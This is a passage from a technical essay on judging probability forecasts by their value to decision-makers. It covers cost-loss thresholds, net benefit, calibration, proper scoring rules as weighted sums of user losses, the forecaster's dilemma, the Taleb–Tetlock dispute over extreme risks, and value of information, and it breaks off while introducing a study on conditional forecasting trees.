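A true positive is a warning followed by the event, and a false positive is a false alarm. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so B's net benefit is 0.015 − 0.035/19 = 0.0132. B's warnings are as useful as 13 correct warnings per 1,000 questions with no false alarms. C's net benefit is 0.0053, and A's is 0.

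Dividing these figures by the base rate of 0.02 gives 0.66, 0.26 and 0 again. The two measures agree in this way whenever the best policy without a forecast is never to act. If always acting is better, as it is for the user who could lose 100, the forecaster adds value only if its net benefit exceeds that of always acting.

When users disagree about the threshold, an evaluator can plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues did this for 740 men whose blood tests had suggested prostate cancer, 192 of whom had it. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers thought most men's thresholds would fall between 10% and 40%, so doctors could favor the model without agreeing on an exact figure.

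### Why calibration matters to users with other thresholds

C's value of −2.5 comes from overstating the risk. A user who stands to lose 5 should take precautions when the forecast is above 20%. C gives 30% to 300 questions, so this user spends 300 on precautions to prevent losses of 100. Once C's 30% forecasts are corrected to 6.7%, the user never acts and is no worse off than without C. The correction makes no difference to users who stand to lose 20 or 100, because both 30% and 6.7% are above their thresholds.

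A perfectly calibrated forecaster cannot do worse than the baseline for any user of this kind. Across the questions to which such a forecaster gives 10%, users with thresholds below 10% do better by acting, and users with thresholds above it do better by not acting. The same holds for every other probability, so neither always acting nor never acting can beat following the forecasts. Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, but a developer who doesn't know every user's threshold has good reason to aim for near-perfect calibration.

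The harm from poor calibration depends on whether the probabilities are too high or too low and on who uses them. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, calculated the net benefit of several versions of one prediction model for a disease that affects 20% of patients. The versions ranked patients identically but gave them different probabilities.

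| Version of the model | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.1595 | 0.0716 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.1583 | 0.0423 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.1483 | 0.0413 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.0921 | 0.0076 |
| Treat everyone | 0.1579 | 0 |

Overestimating the risk hardly matters at a threshold of 5%, where nearly everyone needs treatment anyway. Underestimating it makes the model worse than treating everyone without a forecast. Yet the version that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it (0.154 against 0.171), which is the wrong ranking for a serious disease with a mild treatment.

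*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The AI models predicted records too rarely, so most of their error came from misses. The physics-based model predicted records more often, and most of its error came from false alarms. The scores differed mainly because of calibration, not because of how well the models distinguished record days from ordinary ones. A user who corrected each model's forecasts against past outcomes might therefore find that they perform about equally well.

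Calibrated probabilities also serve more users than a yes-or-no warning, which sets the same threshold for everyone. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusually high or low readings one day ahead had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble, which runs many forecasts to estimate probabilities, had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

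An evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the outcomes. Many studies instead report potential value, which is the value each user would get from the best of many thresholds tried. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses this method and states that the result is not the value a user would get from a threshold chosen in advance. For forecaster C and the user who could lose 5, the method would pick a threshold above 30% and give a value of 0 instead of the −2.5 the user would have experienced.

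A forecast with a better Brier score can still lead some users to worse decisions. Suppose an event has a true probability of 12%, and a language model gives 15% when asked one way and 1% when asked another. Their average, 8%, has a better expected Brier score than one of the two answers picked at random. But a user with a threshold of 10% should act, and would never do so on the average, but would half the time on the random pick. *Probability Contracts* (2026) tested this kind of averaging on four language-model setups at five cost levels. Averaging always improves the expected Brier score, but it increased the user's loss in 3 of the 20 combinations.

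### What the simple model leaves out

Few precautions prevent the whole loss. Richardson shows that when a precaution prevents only part of it, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the amount of loss that acting prevents. If a precaution costing 1 prevents half of a loss of 20, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. B's user still gains by acting on the 50 questions marked 30%. C's user should now ignore the whole list, but can learn this only from the corrected probability of 6.7%, which is below the new threshold.

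The model also treats the decision as a single choice between acting now and never acting, although users can often wait. Suppose a precaution costs 1 today or 2 next week, when the user will know whether the event is coming. The event has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 20 without the precaution. Waiting costs 2 only if the event is coming, or 0.2 on average, so the user should wait even though 10% is above the usual threshold of 5%. Acting today would be better only if the probability were above 50%. But if the news has only an even chance of arriving in time, waiting costs an average of 11 when the event is coming, and the threshold falls to about 9%. An evaluator therefore needs to know the warnings' accuracy and lead time, and how long each action takes.

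Irreversibility affects how high the probability should be before a user acts. Selling a factory rules out options that a temporary shutdown would keep open, so a firm has reason to require a higher probability before selling. It has reason to act at a lower probability when the loss it is trying to prevent is irreversible. The cost-loss model minimizes average expense over many decisions, but a firm that one loss could bankrupt may not survive to make them. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. A user who especially fears the large loss has a threshold for acting that is below the ratio of cost to loss.

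Finally, the user may be unable to respond to every warning. Suppose a town can inspect only 50 sites a month. B's list has exactly 50 sites and catches 15 of the 20 events. C gives all 300 of its sites the same 30% probability, so the town would have to choose 50 at random and would catch about three events. C then loses its advantage for users with large losses. Flores and colleagues treat such cases as a separate kind of decision, in which ranking quality near the top matters more than a fixed threshold.

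### The dispute over extreme stakes

In the examples so far, each event causes a single known loss. But wars, pandemics and market crashes vary enormously in size, and the largest can account for most of the harm. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, argues that this makes yes-or-no probabilities a poor guide to such risks. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, disagrees. Their joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), distinguished bets with a yes-or-no payoff from real exposures, whose payoffs vary, but they have since disagreed about what that distinction implies.

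The most likely outcome and the average outcome can favor different decisions. If a market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%, it will probably rise, but the average result is a loss of 1.1%. A trader who predicts a rise can therefore still sensibly bet on a fall.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, measures how much the size of the loss matters. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and the event is a loss of at least 20. Someone who treats the loss as exactly 20 would take the precaution once the event's probability passes a threshold of 5%. If losses follow a normal distribution and the event is a one-in-a-hundred case, the average loss when it happens is about 14% above the cutoff, so the threshold should be 4.4%. Pareto distributions have a much heavier tail. For the one that matches the "80/20" rule,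 the average loss is more than seven times the cutoff, so the threshold should be about 0.7%.

The tail index measures how quickly larger losses become less likely, and a lower index means a heavier tail. At 1 or below, the average loss is mathematically infinite, and the ratio of cost to loss is zero. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put the index for pandemic deaths below 1. They conclude that society should not wait for a reliable forecast before acting against a possible pandemic. They argue that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, just as passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should leave the plane while they can. They require "evidence of no harm" rather than evidence of harm, but only for systemic risks that grow by multiplication, as infections do.

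Deaths cannot exceed the world's population of about 8 billion, so the average is finite. With that cap, pandemics that kill at least 1 million people would kill about 9 million on average if the tail index were 1, and about 89 million if it were 0.5. A threshold therefore exists, but it differs about tenfold between these two values of the index. This supports Taleb's view that the shape of the tail can matter more than a slightly more accurate probability.

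Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that any precaution rests on an unstated probability estimate. Society cannot guard against every imaginable catastrophe, so someone has to judge which ones are plausible enough to justify the expense. The three propose that forecasters estimate the probabilities and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept.

Their illustration uses rough estimates of forecasting skill. To catch half of all events, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 99% of events, the rates would be 90% and 96%. On the 1,000 questions above, the superforecasters would then raise about 880 false alarms, only slightly better than acting every time. In these terms, Taleb's position amounts to setting a very low threshold for a particular class of risks. Better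 forecasting would still reduce false alarms at such a low threshold, but not by much.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the idea that the two approaches complement each other. They asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent US president would have done if intelligence briefings in the fall of 2019 had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

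In the cost-loss model, moving a forecast from 15% to 17% matters only to users with thresholds between those figures, and a user with a threshold of 16% gains just 1% of the loss at stake. Moving it from 1% to 10% changes the decision for many more users, and one with a threshold of 5% gains 5% of the loss. Taleb's example therefore shows only that some improvements in accuracy are worth little.

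Taleb and colleagues also give a formula that suggests how to make yes-or-no forecasts more useful for extreme risks. The expected loss from events above a cutoff equals the cutoff times the probability of exceeding it, plus the sum (strictly, the integral) of the probabilities of exceeding every higher level. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of a loss of at least 20, 0.2% for at least 200 and 0.02% for at least 2,000. Using only the 2% forecast, the expected loss appears to be 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which would not justify a precaution costing 1. Using all three, it is at least

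0.02 × 20 + 0.002 × 180 + 0.0002 × 1,800 = 1.12

If the precaution prevents losses of every size, it is now worth taking. So asking several questions about the same risk can capture much of what one question misses. But losses beyond the highest level are still not counted, and the rarest probabilities are the hardest to estimate and check.

Superforecasters made their reputation in tournaments that asked about events experts had judged 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their training methods will probably fall toward zero as events become rarer, and they wrote that nobody knew how rare events had to be before it disappeared. Taleb and colleagues argue that good results on ordinary questions provide no information about expected losses from rare, extreme events.

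The two sides also disagree about who must justify a decision when the probability is unknown. If a new technology has a frightening but speculative worst case and the risk is systemic, Taleb's rule would put the burden on its developers. Tetlock and colleagues object that without some estimate of probability, anyone who can invent a worst-case story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle collider. They ask how improbable such a story must be before Taleb would dismiss it. In 2023, Taleb and colleagues replied that understanding the type of distribution a risk follows is different from forecasting, but they named no figure. Their distinction works fairly well for pandemics, which have a long record. A new technology has no such record, so deciding whether it poses a systemic risk also requires a judgment of probability.

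## Choosing a score that matches the decision

The engineer in the flood example closes the road when the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. Forecasts of 3% and 8% lead to the same decision, so a score designed for the engineer should grade them alike and penalize errors that move the forecast across 10%. The Brier and log scores do not single out any threshold. A theorem shows that they, like all proper scores for yes-or-no events, are weighted sums of the losses of users with different thresholds, so an evaluator who chooses a score also chooses how much weight each user gets.

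### A proper score adds up many users' losses

For a single user whose threshold is t, a false alarm is worse than not acting by t times the loss, and a miss is worse than acting by (1 − t) times the loss. For the engineer, these fractions are 0.1 and 0.9.

Suppose many users read the same forecast f, and each user acts if f is above their own threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

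If the event happens, the users with thresholds above f did not act, and each loses 1 − t. Adding up these losses from t = f to t = 1 gives (1 − f)²/2. If the event does not happen, the users with thresholds below f acted unnecessarily, and each loses t. Adding up these losses from t = 0 to t = f gives f²/2. Doubling both results gives the Brier score in each case, (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not.

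Other mixes of users give other scores. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, then

score if the event happens = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from f to 1
score if it does not = ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to f

Any score built this way is proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the event's true probability p, whatever the weights. Users do best by acting when p is above their threshold t, and a forecast of p leads all of them to do so. A different forecast f changes decisions only for users whose thresholds lie between f and p, and it raises each one's expected loss by |p − t|.

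Conversely, essentially every proper score for yes-or-no events has this form. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace the idea to work from 1966 and credit the most general version to Schervish in 1989.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) uses the theorem to explain why accuracy matters to practical people. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may later have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walk, or accept a bet. They don't know which decision will come up, but they can value their belief by averaging how useful it would be across the decisions they expect. Levinstein concludes that any proper score could be right for somebody, and that one person will usually need different scores for different questions. An evaluator could therefore score an advisor's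 flood forecasts with one set of weights and its election forecasts with another.

### The weights behind the usual scores

| Score | Weight on threshold t | Users it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | All at 50% | Those for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful |
| Brier score | 2 at every threshold | An even spread |
| Log score | 1/(t(1 − t)) | Mostly those with thresholds close to 0 or 1 |

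Buja and colleagues list the Brier weight as 1, which gives half the squared error. The factor of two does not affect any ranking.

The weights determine how much an error costs. Suppose a forecast is 8 percentage points too low. The expected penalty in Brier score is 0.08² = 0.0064 wherever the error falls. In log score it is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Under the logarithmic score, forecasting 42% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.013 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the expected loss. Forecasting 2% when the true probability is 10% adds 0.084 nats, more than six times as much. The second error is usually far worse for someone guarding against a rare disaster, because it understates the risk by a factor of five.

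The users in Richardson's list, from aircraft dispatchers to road gritters, act at probability thresholds between 1% and 12.5%. The Brier score puts only about an eighth of its weight on thresholds of 12.5% or less, and most of the rest on users who would wait to act until the event was fairly likely.

The log score gives more weight to low thresholds, including implausibly low ones. Thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% get almost as much weight as those between 1% and 10%, though a user with a threshold of 0.01% would take the precaution nearly every time, whatever the forecast. The total weight near zero is infinite, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Forecaster C gave 0% to 700 of the 1,000 questions. If one of those had been a turning point, C would have ranked last by the log score permanently, but its Brier score would have risen by only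 0.001.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, call all three sets of weights "pathological". The term seems right for percent correct, and for the log score if the aim is to serve users with ordinary thresholds. It is harsh for the Brier score, because an even spread is defensible for a benchmark whose users are unknown. But an even spread is a poor guess for an advisor on rare and costly events, whose users have low thresholds.

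### One known threshold

If the advisor serves one user whose threshold is well established, the evaluator can put all the weight there. The score is then

((1 − t) × misses + t × false alarms) / number of questions

This score equals (1 − t) times the base rate minus the net benefit, that is, (1 − t) × (base rate − net benefit), so an evaluator who has calculated one can work out the other.

Scoring forecasts at a single threshold removes much of the luck that is irrelevant to the decision. In the earlier benchmark of 10,000 questions, A finished ahead of B about one time in three because of luck on the 9,000 ordinary questions. A user with a 5% threshold would act on both A's 55% and B's 45% on the ordinary questions, so they would no longer affect the comparison. B would then finish ahead almost every time, if the turning points are independent.

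The score is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, but other reports can do equally well. With the engineer's threshold of 10%, forecasts of 11% and 90% always score the same. An advisor graded this way has no reason to say which it believes, and the evaluator will not notice poor calibration away from the threshold. The score also depends heavily on getting the threshold right. Buja and colleagues point out that people rarely know their costs precisely and recommend averaging over a range of thresholds instead.

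### A range of plausible thresholds

Buja and colleagues propose a family of weights borrowed from the beta distribution:

w(t) ∝ t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1)

The Brier score is the case α = β = 1, and the log score is the case α = β = 0. When α and β are both positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β). As they grow in a fixed ratio, the weight concentrates around this average, and the score approaches the score for that threshold alone.

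With α = 2 and β = 38, for example, the average threshold is 5%, and about 90% of the weight lies between 1% and 12.5%, the range of Richardson's users. The table compares this score with the others on the 1,000 questions from earlier. The log scores have their signs reversed so that lower is better for every score. The beta weights add up to 1.

| Forecaster | Share wrong | Brier | Log | 5% threshold | Beta (2, 38) |
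|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0.0190 | 0.0176 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.0155 | 0.062 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0350 | 0.124 | 0.0140 | 0.0140 |
| C, corrected | 0.020 | 0.0187 | 0.073 | 0.0140 | 0.0117 |

No forecast reaches 50%, so every system has the same share of wrong answers. The Brier and log scores rank C last, behind A, which gives every question the same probability. Scoring at the 5% threshold ranks A last, but C's score doesn't improve when its overstated risks are corrected. The beta score also ranks A last, and C's score does improve with the correction.

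A simpler version weights thresholds evenly, as the Brier score does, but only between the lowest and highest plausible thresholds. An evaluator can calculate it by moving every forecast outside that range to the nearest end and then taking the Brier score. Flores and colleagues proposed this clipped score for yes-or-no classifiers. It suits an evaluator who can name a range but has no view about which thresholds within it are more common. Its drawback is that forecasts beyond the same end of the range score the same, such as 30% and 90% when the range ends at 12.5%.

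Schneider and colleagues extend the idea to other kinds of decisions. Each of their prior-weighted utility metrics is the average loss over a family of decisions, weighted by a prior, which is how likely each version of the decision is. For yes-or-no actions, this average is a weighted proper score of the kind above.

For yes-or-no actions, the Brier score, the log score and percent correct each rank forecasters as some prior would, with the weights listed earlier. Expected calibration error, a common summary of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, does not correspond to any prior. It depends on how forecasts are grouped, whereas each user's loss depends on one forecast and one outcome at a time.

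None of the seven standard classification metrics they examined suits a user who can respond to only a fixed number of warnings, such as the town that can inspect 50 sites a month. Their proof considers a case where no events happen, so every choice of 50 sites does equally well, but two forecasters can still have different Brier scores. For this user, they recommend measuring the share of top-ranked cases where the event happens, averaged over plausible list lengths.

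To test their metrics, Schneider and colleagues built ten classification models and ten models that predict quantities, and ran each group on five datasets. They ranked the models by each metric and by the benefit to simulated users, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite ones. Across 100 samples of test data, the new metrics' rankings agreed best with the rankings by user benefit for the decisions they were built for. This is weak evidence in their favor, since the simulated users faced the same kinds of decisions that the metrics are based on.

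Their study of a wind-farm operator is a harder test. The operator bids to supply electricity a day ahead, before knowing the market prices that affect its payoffs, and may pay a penalty if production is above or below the bid. The median tau was 0.16 for both new metrics and between −0.24 and 0.09 for the six standard ones. A tau of 0.16 means that the metric put about 58% of pairs of models in the right order, only slightly better than chance. The middle 90% of results ran from −0.16 to 0.38 for one new metric and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the other, so either could also put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one.

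The new metrics did better in studies of credit approval and peer-to-peer lending. Schneider and colleagues report that the metrics reliably matched the lenders' payoffs, even though some real costs were far from the assumed ones. This suggests that a rough guess at users' thresholds may be good enough if the evaluator has correctly identified the kind of decision they face. The wind-farm result suggests that even a well-chosen metric can't replace calculating the user's actual profits and losses when the data exist.

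### A curve over all thresholds

When users' thresholds are unknown or disputed, an evaluator can plot the loss at each threshold instead of averaging. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues proposed such plots in 2016 and called them Murphy diagrams. Four points from the diagram for the 1,000 questions are:

| Threshold | A | B | C | C, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0098 | 0.0053 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
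| 5% | 0.0190 | 0.0065 | 0.0140 | 0.0140 |
| 20% | 0.0160 | 0.0110 | 0.0560 | 0.0160 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The Brier score is twice the area under a forecaster's curve. Most of C's bad Brier score comes from the peak in its curve around 20% to 30%, where its exaggerated warnings lead users to act needlessly.

Every proper score is a weighted sum of points on a forecaster's curve, so if one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no proper score can rank that forecaster worse. Corrected C's curve, for example, is never above the original C's. The curves of B and C cross at 2%, so their ranking depends on the weights, and someone who wanted either one to win could find a proper score that favors it. The evaluator should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, just as with a single threshold.

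A Murphy diagram shows the same losses as the decision curves that medical researchers use, but on a different scale. Its main weakness is that when curves cross, it does not show which advisor is better overall. It is therefore better for comparing a few advisors than for ranking hundreds of entrants on a leaderboard.

### Scores for quantities

Some decisions depend on how large something will be, such as the height of a river or the fall in a country's output. The forecaster then gives a probability distribution, and the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every level z, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower and calculates the Brier score of that probability. It then adds up the results over all levels:

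CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is z or lower, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is z or lower and 0 otherwise.

The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each level by a weight w(z), then adds up the results. If a river floods the town at 4 meters, the evaluator can give levels below 4 meters a weight of zero. The score suits users who care about several degrees of severity rather than one yes-or-no question, like those in the dispute over extreme stakes.

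The drawback of a sharp cutoff is that two forecasts that agree above 4 meters get the same score even if they differ completely below it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes an alternative in which the weight rises gradually around the chosen level.

The thresholds weighted in this score are river levels, not the probabilities at which people act. At each level, the score still uses the Brier score, which gives equal weight to every probability at which a user might act. If the people guarding against a 6-meter flood would act on a 1% chance, the threshold-weighted CRPS will still give little weight to the difference between a 0.5% forecast and a 2% forecast. Lerch and colleagues also describe a version that uses the log score at each level, and an evaluator could use a beta score in the same way.

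### The forecaster's dilemma

Emphasizing rare events by scoring only the cases where the event happened rewards forecasters who always predict it. For example, an evaluator who compares advisors only on what they said before past crises will favor one who always predicts disaster.

If only the events that happened count, a forecast's Brier score is (1 − f)², and the best possible forecast is always 100%. A milder version, which counts every case but gives more weight to the ones where the event happened, has the same fault. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the score by k when the event happens. For a true probability p, the expected score is

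kp(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best forecast:

f = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The forecast that scores best equals the true probability p only if k = 1. With k = 10 and a true probability of 5%, a forecaster scores best by reporting 34%. Lerch and colleagues cite a general proof that multiplying any proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The weights discussed earlier avoid this because they depend on the user's threshold or the level in question, not on the outcome.

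On the 20 turning points alone, A's Brier score would be 0.96, B's 0.62 and C's 0.49. Always predicting 100% would earn a perfect 0. Correcting C's overstated risks would worsen its score from 0.49 to 0.87, even though the correction harms no user in the cost-loss model.

*Forecaster's dilemma* (Lerch, 2017), a conference talk on the same research, compares two sets of forecasts of the next day's maximum wind speed at 228 German stations from May 2010 to April 2011. One set came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The other came from "Bob", who predicted about 15 meters per second (m/s) every day at every station, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. 90% of the actual readings were between 2.7 and 11.7 m/s.

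| Cases and score (lower is better) | ECMWF | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| All days, CRPS | 1.26 | 8.49 |
| Only readings above 14 m/s, CRPS | 6.87 | 1.80 |
| All days, CRPS with weight only on levels of 14 m/s and above | 0.059 | 0.653 |

On the windiest days, Bob seems far better than ECMWF, one of the world's leading forecasting centers. The weighted score also emphasizes high winds, but it counts the days when Bob predicted a gale and none came, and ECMWF beats Bob on that score by a factor of eleven.

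Judging forecasts only on the periods when a bad outcome occurred can lead an analyst to choose the worse of two serious models. In the talk *Forecaster's dilemma*, Lerch (2016) compared two models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011, one with fixed parameters and one whose parameters changed over time. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the flexible model scored better over all quarters, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330 (lower is better for all scores here). Among quarters of weak growth alone, the fixed model was slightly ahead by the CRPS (0.654 against 0.659) and clearly ahead by the log score (1.63 against 2.02). The flexible model again scored better, by 0.052 to 0.062, on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which emphasized weak growth but kept all quarters.

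Comparing forecasters only on extreme outcomes is more misleading when events are harder to predict. Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes that were partly predictable and partly random. An "extremist" knew the predictable part perfectly but always added a large constant to the forecast. Among the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist beat a perfect forecaster when the random part was large, but lost when outcomes were highly predictable. Turning points in politics and economics are hard to predict, so comparing forecasts of them this way is especially likely to favor alarmists.

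Public debate often judges forecasters in this way. Lerch and colleagues cite the fame of economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, and Italy's supreme court confirmed their acquittal in 2015. Forecasters who expect such treatment have good reason to exaggerate. According to ECMWF's *The challenge of weather forecast verification* (2016), the statistician Tilmann Gneiting said at a workshop there that forecasters face a choice between giving their best forecast and protecting themselves from blame.

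Evaluators can safely group questions by forecast, unlike by outcome, because the forecasts were made before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, an evaluator can take every question to which a forecaster gave a probability of at least 30% and check how many turned out yes. Selecting questions by topic or stakes is also safe if the evaluator does it in advance.

### Limits of weighting

A better score cannot make up for too few events. In the earlier benchmark with only 100 questions about turning points, there was a 17% chance that none of the five that B flagged would happen. A would then win under the 5% threshold too, because B would have five false alarms and A would have none.

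Lerch noted in a 2016 talk that if every outcome falls below the level where the weight begins, the threshold-weighted CRPS depends only on how much probability each forecaster placed above that level. The forecaster who placed less there gets the better score, even if the truth was closer to the other forecast. An evaluator who sets the level at a once-in-a-century flood and collects ten years of data will probably learn only which forecaster gave such floods the least probability.

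Weighting also makes results noisier, because a few outcomes count for more. On the 1,000 questions, luck typically moves the gap between A and B by about 0.002 under the Brier score and 0.003 under the 5% threshold. The weighting is still worthwhile in this case, because the expected gap grows more, from 0.004 to 0.0125. But a single-threshold score ignores every question on which two advisors recommend the same action. If their recommendations differ on only ten of 1,000 questions, the comparison depends on those ten outcomes.

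Lerch and colleagues tested whether weighting helps identify the better of two forecasts. They drew data from a normal distribution and compared the correct forecast with one that had heavier tails. As they moved the weight further into the tail, they enlarged the sample so that about five observations would still fall there. The weighted tests' apparent gain in power came from the larger samples. Given the same samples, a test using the ordinary log score did about as well or better.

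The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain this. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is compares the probabilities the two forecasts gave to all the observed outcomes. The log score makes that comparison using all the data, while a weighted score discards some of the data.

However, finding the true forecast is a different task from finding the most useful one. Real advisors are all somewhat wrong, and the one closest to the truth on average may be wrong in the range where a particular user acts. An evaluator with few events can reasonably use the log score to look for signs that one advisor's forecasts contain more information, and a weighted score to estimate how much those forecasts are worth to the user. If the two scores rank the advisors differently, the Murphy diagram will show which thresholds cause the difference.

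Meteorologists who adjust forecasts for high winds face a similar choice about how much to focus on extremes. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) aims for forecasts that are accurate for extremes and reliable across all the data. An evaluator can apply the same standard by publishing an ordinary Brier or log score next to the weighted one. If an advisor improves on the weighted score but gets much worse on the ordinary one, it may still serve its intended users well, though anyone with a different threshold should check its calibration before relying on it.

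## Choosing questions by what their answers would change

A well-chosen score is little help if the questions have no bearing on the user's decision, so the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of score. The engineer who closes the riverside road would gain nothing from perfect forecasts of riots in the Philippines, but a mediocre forecast of rain upstream might save several cars.

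People who build forecasting tools for governments report that officials often don't know which risks to examine, and want help finding the right question more than they want a probability. This evidence is anecdotal, but an advisor that only answers questions leaves users to work out which ones to ask.

Useful questions are often about indicators, which are earlier events that bear on a larger one. Value of information measures how much it is worth to learn whether an indicator has happened, but researchers use the term in two senses.

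### Two meanings of value of information

In decision analysis, value of information is the expected gain from learning an answer before deciding. It equals the expected loss from the user's best choice without the answer, minus the expected loss when the user can choose after learning it.

Some forecasting researchers use the term for the expected reduction in uncertainty about the larger event. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a certainty and highest at 50%:

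H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

uncertainty removed = H(p) − [q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of the larger event and q is the probability of the indicator. The larger event's probability becomes p₁ if the indicator happens and p₀ if it does not.

Suppose a manufacturer's main supplier has a 10% chance of going bankrupt this year and a 20% chance of missing a debt payment in June. A missed payment would raise the chance of bankruptcy to 34%, and a payment on time would lower it to 4%. The entropy of the bankruptcy forecast is now 0.3251 nats. It would be 0.6410 after a missed payment and 0.1679 after a payment on time, or 0.2626 on average. For anyone who shares these probabilities, learning whether the supplier paid on time would remove an average of 0.0625 nats, about 19% of the current entropy.

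The expected gain in the decision depends on the user. Suppose buying spare stock costs 1 and prevents the whole loss from a bankruptcy.

- **A loss of 5:** The manufacturer's threshold is 20%, so without the answer it buys no stock and expects to lose 0.5. With the answer, it buys stock only after a missed payment, and its expected cost is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.36. The gain is 0.14.
- **A loss of 20:** The threshold is 5%, so without the answer the manufacturer buys stock at a cost of 1. A payment on time would let it skip the purchase, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.84. The gain is 0.16.
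- **A loss of 2.5:** The threshold is 40%, which even a missed payment would not reach. The gain is zero.

The two measures can rank indicators differently. Suppose the supplier also has a 50% chance of reporting a quarterly loss. The chance of bankruptcy would rise to 18% after a loss and fall to 2% after a profit.

| Indicator | Uncertainty removed | Gain if bankruptcy costs 2.5 | Gain if it costs 5 | Gain if it costs 20 |
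|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.0625 nats (19%) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Quarterly loss | 0.0404 nats (12%) | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The quarterly report removes less uncertainty, but it is worth nearly twice as much to a manufacturer that could lose 20, because it has an even chance of making the stock unnecessary.

The theorem about proper scores shows that the uncertainty removed is the sum of the decision gains at all thresholds, each measured as a share of the loss at stake and weighted as in the log score. The uncertainty removed is a reasonable measure for comparing questions when nobody knows who will use the answers. If the users' thresholds are known, an evaluator should calculate the gains at those thresholds directly.

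Both measures assume that the user learns the answer while there is still time to act. A forecast of the answer is worth less. If an advisor raises the chance of a missed payment from 20% to 50%, the chance of bankruptcy rises only to 19%, and a manufacturer that could lose 5 still should not buy stock. A user with threshold t should act when the indicator's probability exceeds

(t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

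When scoring forecasts of the indicator, an evaluator can use a threshold of 53% for the manufacturer that could lose 5 and 3.3% for the one that could lose 20. This assumes that the news behind the forecasts has no other bearing on bankruptcy.

### The conditional trees study

The most detailed attempt to find informative questions is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It starts from a larger question that nobody can resolve soon, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. A conditional tree links these events in order and shows the probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

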